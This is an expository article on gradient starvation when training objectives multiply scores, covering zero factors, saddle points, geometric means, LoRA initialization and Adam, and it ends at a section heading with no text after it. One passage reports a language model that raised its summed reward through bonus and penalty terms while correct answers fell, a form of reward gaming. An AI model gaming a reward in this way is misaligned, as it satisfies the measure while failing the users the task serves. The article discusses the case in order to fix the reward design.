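# Gradient starvation in product-form objectives

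## Objectives that multiply scores together

A product-form objective multiplies several scores into one number, which a computer then tries to make as large as possible by adjusting a system. Engineers use such objectives to choose between designs, and machine-learning researchers use them to train drones and language models. Designers multiply scores when they want all of them to be good at once, but doing so has a side effect on training. The usual training methods calculate how much each small adjustment would raise the objective, and adjust the system accordingly. When one score is close to zero, improving any of the others barely raises the objective, so these methods get almost no signal for improving them, which is known as gradient starvation in a product objective.

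### Gradients and gradient ascent

An objective assigns a number to each possible version of a system, with higher numbers for better versions. Versions differ in their parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as the thickness of a wing panel or the connection strengths in a neural network. The partial derivative ∂J/∂θ₁ is the slope of the objective J along the parameter θ₁ while all other parameters stay fixed. If ∂J/∂θ₁ = 3, raising θ₁ by 0.001 raises J by about 0.003. The gradient, written ∇J, is the list of these slopes for all the parameters, and it points in the direction in which J increases most steeply.

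Gradient ascent computes the gradient, moves every parameter a little in proportion to its own slope, and repeats:

θ ← θ + η∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and η is a small positive number, the step size. (Researchers often minimize a loss instead, using gradient descent, which is the same procedure with the sign reversed.) Each step uses only local slopes. A parameter with slope 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than one with slope 1, and a parameter with slope zero does not move, even if a large change to it would transform the result.

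### Products and weighted sums

Most systems have to do well on several counts, and gradient ascent needs one number. Suppose there are n scores, f₁ to fₙ, each running from 0 (failed) to 1 (fully met). The commonest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which the weights w say how much each score counts:

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

A product objective multiplies them instead, and each score is then a factor:

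P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Designers often take the n-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.35, which looks like a poor result, but their geometric mean is 0.9. The root never changes which of two versions ranks higher. To make some factors count for more, designers raise each factor to a weight.

A weighted sum and a product differ most in how they treat a bad score. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory", meaning that any loss on one criterion can be offset if the gains elsewhere outweigh it. With equal weights on ten scores between 0 and 1, a system can average 0.9 while scoring 0 on one of them. If the product is 0.9, every score must be at least 0.9, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest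 of them.

### Why designers multiply

If every score is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when all of them are 1, so it acts as the logical "and". For scores in between, it is a smooth version of "and", and fuzzy logic, the branch of logic that allows degrees of truth, has long used it that way. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) places the geometric mean in a family of averages controlled by one parameter. The geometric mean lies between the arithmetic mean, which lets high scores make up for a weak one, and the minimum, at the far end of the family, which depends only on the weakest score. Combining a score x with itself gives x under the geometric mean but x² under the raw product.

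Outside machine learning, the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Index* multiplies scores together by taking the geometric mean of a country's health, education and income indices. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean. Critics complained that the new formula made Africa look much worse. According to the reply in NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us about Africa*, the purpose of the change was "imperfect substitutability", so that a country gains more from improving whatever it has least of.

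Engineers have a further reason to multiply scores, which is that a sum cannot select some compromises at all. Frommann compared several formulas on curves of the best available trade-offs between two costs, each between 0 and 1, where lowering one cost always raises the other. One curve bulged toward higher costs in the middle, with both costs about 0.56 at the even compromise and costs of 0 and 1 at either end. An equally weighted sum prefers the ends, where the average cost is only 0.5. Frommann tried 99 weightings, and the sum selected an end of the curve every time. The multiplied version turned each cost c into a score of 1 − c² and took a weighted geometric mean of the scores. It could select designs in the middle, because a cost of 1 gives a score of 0 and so a total of 0. Frommann notes that some of this avoidance of the ends comes from the particular scoring formula and not from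 multiplication in general.

Most of the recent interest in products comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For example, a drone's policy takes in the current rotation and the pilot's command and puts out motor settings, while a language model's policy takes in a question and puts out an answer. Each trial earns a numerical reward, and the objective J(θ) is the average reward that the policy earns with parameters θ. Often the reward can't be differentiated, because it comes from a physics simulator or a program that checks answers. A policy gradient method instead runs many trials, in which the policy chooses partly at random, and then changes the parameters to make the choices from high-reward trials more probable. The gradient of J is the average over trials of R × ∇log π, where R is the trial's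 reward and π is the probability that the policy gave to the choices it made. The method estimates this average from the sampled trials and uses the estimate for gradient ascent. If R is a product, one zero factor makes R zero for the whole trial, however high the other factors are.

*How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) trains a drone controller on a product of scores. An earlier controller from the same research group had learned from a sum of five terms, two of which had a coefficient of a billion. Its policies flew well in simulation, but only one out of dozens was controllable on the real aircraft, and that one shook and overheated the motors. Mysore and colleagues blamed the summed reward. They argued that training on a sum can settle on neglecting one objective if the others contribute enough reward, so the designer has to keep retuning the weights. They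 replaced the five terms with the geometric mean of three scores between 0 and 1, for following the pilot's command, for smoothness and for a sensible level of thrust. The first score was zero for errors of 300 degrees per second or more. Multiplying also removed the problem of units, because doubling the scale of one factor doubles the whole product and doesn't change how policies compare. Adding a constant to a factor, or clipping it, does change its influence.

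A product lets the agent offset a poor score with a better one elsewhere, but only up to a limit. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 0.25, and so do 0.25 and 1, so doubling one factor makes up for halving another. But a factor of 0.01 holds the total to at most 0.01, even if every other factor is perfect, and a factor of zero makes the total zero regardless of the others. Mysore and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limit when they write that a product does not allow such offsetting.

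*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts: correctness, a bonus for answers that drew on the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model was gaining reward from the parts other than correctness. One project cannot show how often sums fail in this way, but Verma's diagnosis is consistent with how sums work. The model could earn each part independently, and new weights would only have changed which parts it could exploit. To repair the reward, Verma kept correctness as a separate term and multiplied the other four parts by a gate, a number that is zero for a wrong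 answer and grows as the answer improves.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also combines a sum with a product. It multiplies a weighted sum of criterion scores by pass/fail switches. One switch makes the whole reward zero, however well the answer does on optional criteria, if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met.

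Verma also acknowledges a drawback of the gate. It is meant to remove the gradient towards the side rewards when the answer is wrong, but on a task so hard that nearly every answer is wrong, it stays shut and the model learns nothing about the behaviour those rewards encourage. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which describes a way of rewarding the steps in a model's reasoning, notes that the length term can cancel the quality term in a sum, while a single category of bad step can wipe out the reward in a pure product.

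### A two-factor example

Suppose for simplicity that the parameters are two scores, f₁ = 0.01 and f₂ = 0.8. The slope of the product f₁f₂ along each score equals the other score, so it is 0.8 along f₁ and 0.01 along f₂.

| Objective | Value at (0.01, 0.8) | Slope along the first score | Slope along the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
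| Geometric mean | 0.089 | 4.5 | 0.056 |

When the first score is 0.01, raising the second from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.001 to the product. At scores of 0.01 and 0.8, the product has a slope of 0.8 in the first score and 0.01 in the second, a ratio of 80 to 1. Taking the square root makes both slopes larger but leaves their ratio unchanged, so gradient ascent moves in the same direction on the geometric mean as on the product.

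That direction is reasonable because the first score is the one that needs work. If that score can move freely, gradient ascent soon raises it. With a step size of 0.1, a single step under the product takes the first score from 0.01 to 0.09, which makes the slope along the second score nine times as large. The product causes problems when the first score does not respond to small changes in the system's actual parameters. For example, a drone may be so far off course that slightly better steering still earns zero. The first score then stays where it is, and the gradient for the second score, which training could have improved, is a hundredth of what it would be under a sum, or zero if the first score is exactly zero.

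The Human Development Index also multiplies scores together, so the same effect appears without any training. If two countries have equal life expectancy, the one with better schooling and higher incomes gains more index points from an extra year of life expectancy. Whether that is a fault depends on what the index is for. In an objective that has to guide learning, progress on one factor can go almost unrewarded until another improves.

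### Other meanings of "gradient starvation"

The term "gradient starvation" already has another meaning in machine learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined it to describe how the most common features in a dataset keep a neural network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. The best-known account, *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), studies networks trained to classify examples. The standard loss for that task, cross-entropy, is large when the network misclassifies an example. As the network assigns the correct class a probability closer to one, the loss shrinks towards zero, and so does the example's contribution to the gradient. If one easily learned feature is enough to classify most examples, those examples soon produce little gradient for learning any other feature.

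One test of gradient starvation used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, where guessing would have scored 50%. The network had relied on colour and learned too little about shape. This objective doesn't multiply scores, and the cause of the starvation is nearly the opposite of the cause in a product objective. The gradient shrinks here because the network already does well using one feature, whereas in a product it shrinks because the system does badly on one factor.

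*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a problem in a training method that samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and the group contributes no gradient. This can happen with a single right-or-wrong score and no multiplication, but a product with a factor stuck at zero also produces such groups.

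Below, "starvation" has the narrower meaning given in the opening paragraph: the other factors of a product lose training signal because one factor is at or near zero.

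## What the derivative says when one or more factors are zero

By the product rule, when one factor is zero, the other factors receive no gradient, but the zero factor may still receive one. Whether training can continue therefore depends on how many factors are zero and whether small parameter changes can still change their values.

### The gradient of a product

Take two factors, f₁ and f₂, and raise them by small amounts a and b. The new product is

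(f₁ + a)(f₂ + b) = f₁f₂ + af₂ + bf₁ + ab

If a and b are both 0.001, then ab is a millionth, which hardly matters next to af₂ and bf₁. The slope along each factor is therefore the other factor. The ab term matters only when both factors are at or very near zero, because af₂ and bf₁ are then also at or very near zero.

With n factors, the slope along each one is the product of all the others:

∂P/∂fᵢ = Mᵢ, where Mᵢ is the product of every factor except fᵢ

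At scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the slopes are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Each slope Mᵢ is the product of the other factors, but it can't be calculated as P/fᵢ when fᵢ is zero, because that means dividing zero by zero. TensorFlow (2015), Google's machine-learning library, avoids the division by multiplying all the entries before the i-th one, then all the entries after it, and then the two results together.

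These are slopes along the scores themselves. When a single parameter in θ can affect several scores at once, the chain rule gives the gradient of the product as a sum with one term per factor:

∇P = M₁∇f₁ + M₂∇f₂ + … + Mₙ∇fₙ

Here ∇fᵢ is the factor's gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases the factor fastest, and Mᵢ is its multiplier. A factor contributes nothing if either its multiplier or its gradient is zero. Nonzero terms can also cancel, as they do at the best compromise between two conflicting factors.

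Multipliers can be small even when every factor is close to 1. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) considers a chain of 100 steps, such as a long piece of reasoning, in which every step must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, each multiplier is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.0062, and the paper calls the resulting objective "nearly unlearnable". That description fits a parameter that affects only one step, but it is too strong for a skill that all the steps share, because the gradient for a shared skill is the sum of 100 such terms, or about 0.62. Raising the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.96 almost triples the success rate of the whole chain, from 0.6% to 1.7%. At a success rate of 0.5 per step, however, even the sum of the 100 terms is only about 10⁻²⁸.

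A computer can also round a very small product to exactly zero. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) warn in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that multiplying many small numbers can cause this. Fifty factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁵⁰, which is smaller than any positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store, so the product becomes zero. The derivative with respect to each factor is the product of the other 49, or 10⁻⁴⁹, which also rounds to zero.

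### One zero factor

Suppose that one factor, fₖ, is zero and the rest are not. Every multiplier except Mₖ includes fₖ, so every term but one drops out of the gradient:

∇P = Mₖ∇fₖ

For a product of three scores at 0, 0.8 and 0.9, the slopes along the scores are 0.72, 0 and 0. The two good scores get no signal, but the bad one gets a strong signal, which grows as the other scores improve. If the scores can move freely, one gradient step with step size 0.1 raises the first from 0 to 0.072. The slopes along the other two then become 0.065 and 0.058, so all three scores can improve from there.

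Engineers rely on this behaviour when they add new parts to a trained neural network. They often start one of two multiplied quantities at zero so that the new part doesn't disrupt the network at first. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes ControlNet, which adds a trainable branch to an image generator through layers whose weights start at zero. Each of these layers multiplies its input by its weights. The slope along the input equals the weight, which is zero, so at first no gradient reaches the layers behind it. The slope along the weight equals the input, which isn't zero, so the first training step changes the weight and gradient can then reach those layers. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) does the same with a single number that scales a layer's contribution. The same product rule applies, although these methods multiply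 weights and inputs rather than scores.

A zero start can still slow training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune a large model, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product BA of two smaller matrices. B starts at zero and A at random values, so A can't change until B does. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), this makes training converge significantly more slowly than adjusting all of the model's weights, particularly with small step sizes. A variant that starts both matrices at random nonzero values converges faster.

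When the factors share parameters, a single zero causes another problem. The gradient is Mₖ∇fₖ, which has no term for how a step changes the other factors. Suppose a drone scores zero for following commands and 0.9 for smooth flight. If the quickest way to improve the first score makes the flight rougher, nothing in the gradient opposes the loss of smoothness until the first score rises above zero.

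### Two or more zero factors

If two or more factors are zero, the whole gradient is zero, because each multiplier leaves out only one factor and so still contains a zero. TensorFlow's code treats this as a separate case and returns a zero gradient for every factor.

The system can still improve when two factors are zero. At scores of 0, 0 and 0.9, raising both zeros to 0.1 lifts the product to 0.009, but raising either one alone leaves it at 0. The improvement comes entirely from the product of the two increases, a second-order term that the gradient leaves out.

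Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, note that if both LoRA matrices start at zero, "no learning occurs". *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) reduces the problem to two numbers, x and y, whose product should reach a target s. With very small training steps, they change at the rates

dx/dt = (s − xy)y and dy/dt = (s − xy)x

Suppose s = 1. From x = 0.5 and y = 0, y starts to rise at a rate of 0.5, and once y is above zero, x rises too. From x = 0 and y = 0, both rates stay at zero, so the product never reaches its target. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) considers starting both matrices at zero because that would satisfy its condition for stable training at any step size. It rejects the idea, partly because training would halt.

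The point where x and y are both zero is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to improvement. The product rises if x and y move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) studies a chain of multiplied numbers that training adjusts to match a nonzero target. It shows that training can get stuck before the product reaches the target only at saddle points where at least two of the numbers are zero, so a single zero never stops training in this setting.

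More zeros make the region around the stuck point flatter. Suppose that m factors are zero, and move the parameters a small distance t in a direction along which each of those factors has a nonzero slope. If the slopes are a₁ to aₘ, the factors become approximately a₁t to aₘt. Writing C for the product of the remaining factors, the whole product is approximately

P ≈ C × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ × tᵐ

The table gives the product after a step of 0.1, with C and all the slopes equal to 1.

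| Number of zero factors | Product after the step | First derivative that isn't zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | First |
| 2 | 0.01 | Second |
| 3 | 0.001 | Third |
| 5 | 0.00001 | Fifth |

The last column follows from applying the product rule repeatedly. Differentiating a product k times gives a sum of terms, each of which distributes the k differentiations among the factors in some way. A term can be nonzero only if every zero factor is differentiated at least once, so with m zero factors, all derivatives of order less than m are zero.

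The change from two zeros to three matters most. With two, the second derivatives, which measure curvature, still reveal a direction of improvement, and mathematicians call the saddle point strict. With three or more, the second derivatives are also zero, so the saddle point is not strict. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves that the same threshold holds for networks that multiply matrices. When all the matrices are zero, the saddle point is strict for two matrices but not for three or more. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) points out that non-strict saddle points block standard arguments for why training succeeds. Those arguments rely on curvature to show that gradient methods almost always avoid saddle points. Wendin and Altafini warn that progress near a non-strict saddle point may become so slow that people stop training too early. A small random disturbance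 still moves the system off the saddle point, but the system may then spend a long time on the surrounding plateau.

### Flat factors

A single zero factor stops training if its own gradient is also zero. The only term left in the product's gradient is Mₖ∇fₖ, which is then zero too. Clipping, which replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself, often causes this. For example, if a drone's score is zero for all errors of 300 degrees per second or more, reducing an error from 400 to 399 leaves both that score and the product at zero. The gradient gives no signal for improving any of the scores, and a small disturbance doesn't help because the error stays far above 300.

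A factor can be flat over almost all of its possible inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues analyse a formula for "and" that adds n scores, subtracts n − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its gradient is nonzero for only 1/n! of the possible inputs, which is half for two scores but less than 1% for five. A factor that combined five checks with this formula would be both zero and flat for more than 99% of possible inputs.

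Smooth scores have a related problem that the LoRA comparison doesn't show. A network weight can go below zero, so it can have a slope at zero. A score that can't go below zero is at its minimum when it equals zero, and a smooth function has no slope at a minimum unless the parameters are at the edge of their allowed range. The score θ², for example, is flat at θ = 0. A smooth score between 0 and 1 is therefore normally flat when it is exactly zero, and one such score makes the whole gradient vanish. For a zero factor to still provide a gradient, its score usually has to be able to go negative or have a sharp corner at zero. At a corner, the slope differs on each side, and the software's convention determines which value training uses.

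Many designers avoid exact zeros by producing scores with the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. But a sigmoid score f has a slope of f(1 − f), so at f = 0.0001 its slope is also about 0.0001. The low factor's own term in the gradient is therefore tiny even if all the other factors are perfect, and the low factor also shrinks the other factors' terms.

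A factor whose gradient is zero does much less harm when its value isn't also zero. If clipping holds a score at 1, that score adds no term of its own to the gradient, but the terms for the other scores keep their full size. If a floor holds it at 0.01, those terms shrink to 1% of that size.

When one factor in a product is zero, the terms of the derivative that come from differentiating the other factors are all zero. The whole derivative is zero only if the zero factor's own derivative is also zero at that point or a second factor is zero.

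### Negative factors

Some scores can fall below zero. Without clipping, a tracking score of 1 − e/300, where e is the drone's error in degrees per second, becomes −1 at an error of 600. If one factor is negative and the rest are positive, the product's slope with respect to each positive factor is negative, so gradient ascent pushes those factors down. At scores of −0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is −0.08 and the slopes are 0.4, −0.16 and −0.1. Training correctly raises the negative score, but it also lowers the two positive ones, because smaller positive factors bring a negative product closer to zero.

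Two negative factors are worse, because their product is positive. Scores of −0.5, −0.8 and 1 multiply to 0.4, which is higher than the 0.36 from scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The slopes along the two negative scores are −0.8 and −0.5, so gradient ascent makes both scores more negative. If the scores have no lower limit, a system with scores of −2, −2 and 1 gets 4, while a perfect system gets only 1.

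Two negative factors give a positive product. This is harmless in LoRA, where only the product affects the model, so −2 × −2 is as good a way to make 4 as 2 × 2. In a product of scores, each factor has its own meaning, and two negative scores can make a failure look like a success. Clipping the scores at zero prevents this, but it creates a flat region that stops training. Taking a root doesn't help either, because two negative scores still give a positive product, and a negative number has no real square root or fourth root.

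### What the geometric mean changes

The geometric mean of n positive factors is G = P^(1/n). By the chain rule, its slope along a factor is the product's slope times a number that is the same for all the factors:

∂G/∂fᵢ = (1/n) × P^(1/n − 1) × Mᵢ = G/(n × fᵢ)

If four scores are 0.0001, 1, 1 and 1, their product is 0.0001 and their geometric mean is 0.1. Each partial derivative of the geometric mean equals the matching derivative of the product multiplied by ¼ × 0.0001^(−3/4), which is 250.

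| Objective | Slope along the bad score | Slope along each good score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| Geometric mean | 250 | 0.025 | 10,000 |

As in the two-factor example, taking the root doesn't change the ratio of the slopes. Here it makes each slope 250 times as large. With a step size of 0.001, gradient ascent on the geometric mean raises the bad score by 0.25 and would raise each good score by 0.000025 if it had room to improve. Gradient ascent on the plain product takes the same step if the step size is 0.25. The root makes the good scores' slopes larger in absolute terms, but not relative to the bad score's, and a designer who shrinks the step size to keep the bad score from overshooting loses that gain.

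The root is more useful when all the scores are low. At four scores of 0.1, the product has a slope of 0.001 along each score, while the geometric mean has a slope of 0.25, as it does at four perfect scores. The same step size can therefore work both early and late in training. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so it provides much of this benefit without the root.

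The root creates a new problem when a score is exactly zero. If one score is zero and the other three are 1, the slope along each of the three is still zero, as it is under the product, but the slope along the zero score is infinite. If all four scores are zero and rise together by t, the geometric mean is t and the product is t⁴, so mathematically the root removes the plateau in that direction. But software normally calculates the gradient by multiplying the slope of the root, which is infinite at zero, by the slope of the product, which is zero. The result is "not a number", an error value that the next training step can spread to every parameter the scores depend on.

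## How long gradient descent takes to leave a near-zero product

If several factors are close to zero but not exactly zero, the product still has a small gradient, so gradient descent eventually gets away from the saddle point. A model with only a few numbers shows how long that takes. Take n weights, w₁ to wₙ, and train them until their product P reaches 1, using the squared error ½(1 − P)² as the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes each weight at the rate

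dwᵢ/dt = (1 − P) × Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is the product of all the other weights. The time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.01 one unit of time is 100 steps. While P is near zero, the bracket is close to 1 and each weight changes at the rate Mᵢ. Scores that can move freely change at the same rate when gradient ascent maximises their product, so the escape times for this model also apply to a product objective.

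### The escape time

Suppose that all the weights start at the same small value e. They then stay equal, so one number w describes them all, and while it is small

dw/dt ≈ w^(n − 1)

Dividing both sides by w^(n − 1) and integrating from e up to 1 gives the approximate escape time T:

T ≈ ln(1/e) for n = 2

T ≈ e^(2 − n)/(n − 2) for n = 3 or more

| Number of small weights | Formula | Time from e = 0.01 | Time from e = 0.001 |
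|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/e) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/e | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1/(2e²) | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1/(3e³) | 330,000 | 330 million |

With two weights, w grows in proportion to its own size, so every doubling takes about 0.7 units of time. With four weights, the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 3,750 of the 5,000 units. The product stays below 0.0001 for 99% of the time and then rises to 1 in the last 50 units, so the loss looks flat and then drops suddenly.

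With many weights, gradient descent can be slow to leave a near-zero product even if none of them is tiny. If every weight starts at 0.5, escape takes about 32 units of time with ten weights, about 15,000 with twenty and almost 10 million with thirty.

### Why one small weight is harmless

If one weight starts at zero and the rest at 1, the product also starts at zero, but there is no delay, because the zero weight's multiplier is the product of the other weights, which is 1. With four weights, the product reaches 0.5 after about half a unit of time, compared with 5,000 units when all four start at 0.01.

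The escape time depends on how many weights start small. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) analyzes a chain in which r weights start at a small value and the product of the others stays at a fixed, moderate size. The escape time follows the formulas for r weights, however long the chain is. Raising one of four small weights from 0.01 to 1 before training therefore cuts the escape time from 5,000 units to about 100, which is why warm starts help.

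The pattern also holds in real networks, whose weights are matrices rather than single numbers. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) studies linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Near the saddle point at zero, the weights of a two-layer network grow exponentially, while those of a deeper network follow the slow-then-sudden curve of the one-number model. Rawal and DeWeese prove the same dependence on r for networks with smooth nonlinear steps between the layers, as long as the target has some linear correlation with the input. They tested the formula with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted the formula's one unknown constant at the smallest starting scale, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other scales.

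### Random starts and deep chains

A product of many random weights is usually close to zero even if none of them is especially small. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the resulting delay in gradient descent can grow exponentially with depth. Each layer of the networks in the proof has a single weight, so k layers multiply the input by k weights.

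Shamir's main theorem assumes that the weights start at independent random values with mean zero and variance 1, as in standard Xavier initialisation when each layer has a single weight. The distribution must not be too concentrated near zero, and the average magnitude of a weight must be below 1. The loss must increase with the product P from −½ upwards and reach its minimum below −½, as (P + 1)² does. Gradient descent then almost certainly needs at least exp(ck) steps to get close to the minimum loss, where c is a positive constant independent of k.

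The delay occurs because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the product of the other weights. A weight drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 has an average magnitude just under 0.8. In a chain of 100 weights, each multiplier is a product of 99 of them, so its average magnitude is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shamir shows that the gradient is also very small everywhere near the starting point, so training has to cross a wide flat region in tiny steps. The sign of the target doesn't matter, so a product that should reach 1 would stall in the same way.

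Shamir proves a similar bound for weights that all start close to 1, but that result matters less for products of scores because it requires a negative target. At least one weight must change sign to reach such a target. The weights first shrink together, and the product stays near zero until one of them becomes negative. Shamir notes that earlier work had guaranteed fast convergence for a positive target when every weight starts at 1.

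It is less clear how often this happens with matrices. Shamir trained chains of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices towards a negative target, running each setting 50 times for up to a billion steps. The number of steps seemed to grow exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation, and also when the matrices started very close to the identity matrix, which is the matrix version of 1. It did not seem to grow exponentially when the random variations around the identity were larger. In further trials with other objectives, exponential delays did not seem particularly common. Shamir's explanation is that a matrix can usually go around the flat region, while a single number has to pass through zero to change sign.

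Later work proved that wide layers can remove the exponential delay. In *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) prove that the error shrinks by a constant fraction at each step if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, the layers start at roughly balanced sizes, and the initial loss is lower than that of any solution whose matrix lacks full rank. In *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Du and Hu (2019) show that ordinary random initialisation is very likely to work without the last two conditions if the width grows roughly in proportion to the depth. The number of steps they prove sufficient does not grow with depth.

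Width helps because a wide layer carries the signal through many numbers at once, so a few values near zero don't block it. A product of scores can't benefit in the same way because it multiplies single numbers, as Shamir's chains do, even if the network that produces the scores is very wide.

### LoRA as a two-factor product

LoRA adds the product BA of two trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. B starts at zero, which leaves the model's output unchanged at first. A starts at random values because training would never begin if both were zero, but it can't change until B becomes nonzero.

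Starting one factor at zero delays the escape only slightly when both factors are single numbers. Let x start at a small value e and y at zero, with a target product of 1. While the product is small, x changes at the rate y and y at the rate x. Within about one unit of time, y has almost caught up with x, and both then grow exponentially. The escape takes about ln(2/e) units, only 0.7 longer than if both had started at e. For e = 0.01, that is 5.3 units instead of 4.6.

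*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) proves a matrix version of this result for a simplified task in which fine-tuning has to make a rank-one change to a matrix. When B starts at zero and A's random entries have a small typical size α, the training time grows only as the logarithm of 1/α. The paper also finds that training ends with a lower error when α is smaller. The random A initially points in largely irrelevant directions, and a smaller A gives training more time to align the matrices with the task before the product becomes large.

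Several groups have tried starting both matrices at random nonzero values. In *Beyond Zero Initialization*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave A and B the same variance and subtracted their initial product from the frozen weights, so that the model's initial output was unchanged. They fine-tuned T5-Base, an older language model, on language-understanding tasks. The nonzero start raised accuracy by up to 10% over the standard start at small step sizes, but by only about 1% near the best step size. In one run with a very small step size and an unusually large starting scale, it nearly doubled the speed of training.

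Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found even less difference. They compared standard LoRA with nine variants and tuned the step size for each. On maths problems with the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B, the nonzero start reached 20.98% accuracy and standard LoRA 20.46%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs of standard LoRA. The nonzero start didn't help at the smallest step size either, scoring 6.51% against 6.88% for the standard start. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* likewise found, in more than 3,000 experiments, that well-tuned standard LoRA matches or beats most of its variants. These results fit the logarithmic escape time. With two factors, a zero start does little harm, and a suitable step size makes up for most of it.

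Two other methods also start B at zero but make A smaller, because once B moves, it multiplies A's random starting values and adds noise to the model's output. *Stable-LoRA* shrinks A by a fixed percentage at each early step until its entries are on average no larger than B's. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, start A at a smaller scale. In their measurements on two Llama models, the noise outweighed what training had learned when A started at the standard scale, but not when it started smaller. The smaller scale also let them use a much larger step size for B than for A without making training unstable.

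### What Adam repairs

The escape times so far are for plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, after adding a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to that root to prevent division by zero. If the gradient is steady, the result is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so the parameter moves by about one step size each time.

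Adam removes most of the delay that comes from a small overall scale. With a step size of 0.001, four weights that each start at 0.01 reach 1 in about 1,000 steps under Adam, while plain gradient descent needs about 5 million. This is also why LoRA can start with a small A. Under plain gradient descent, a smaller A would shrink B's first steps in proportion, but Adam cancels that effect.

A larger fixed step size can't replace Adam's adjustment. At the start, each of the four weights has a slope of 10⁻⁶, so a step size of 100,000 would move each weight by 0.1, to 0.11. The slope there is about 0.0013, so the next step would move each weight by 133. The step size has to fall as the gradient grows, which Adam's division does automatically. Shamir suggests that adaptive step sizes might avoid the exponential delay, but the proof doesn't cover them.

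Adam can't enlarge a gradient of exactly zero, because zero divided by Adam's small constant, 10⁻⁸, is still zero. So it doesn't help when two factors are exactly zero, when the only zero factor has zero slope, or when the computer has rounded the gradient to zero. The constant also limits how far Adam can enlarge a tiny gradient. With four weights at 0.001, each weight's gradient is 10⁻⁹ and Adam moves the weights at about 9% of full speed. With five, the gradient is 10⁻¹² and the speed falls to 0.01%.

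Adam also cannot correct an imbalance between factors that depend on the same parameters. If scores of 0.01 and 0.8 each had their own parameter, Adam would move both parameters at the same speed, although their slopes differ by a factor of 80. But most parameters in a neural network affect several scores, and Adam receives only the total gradient for each parameter, in which the multipliers have already scaled down the higher score's contribution.

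Suppose that raising one shared parameter increases the bad score with a slope of 0.02 and lowers the good score with a slope of 1. The product's slope along that parameter is

0.8 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.006

Plain gradient descent would raise the parameter very slowly. Adam raises it at full speed, and the good score falls 50 times as fast as the bad one rises. An equally weighted sum of the two scores would have a slope of −0.98, so it would lower the parameter. Adam changes the size of the step but not the sign of the gradient, so the good score still has almost no influence on the direction.

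## Starvation when rewards come from sampled trials

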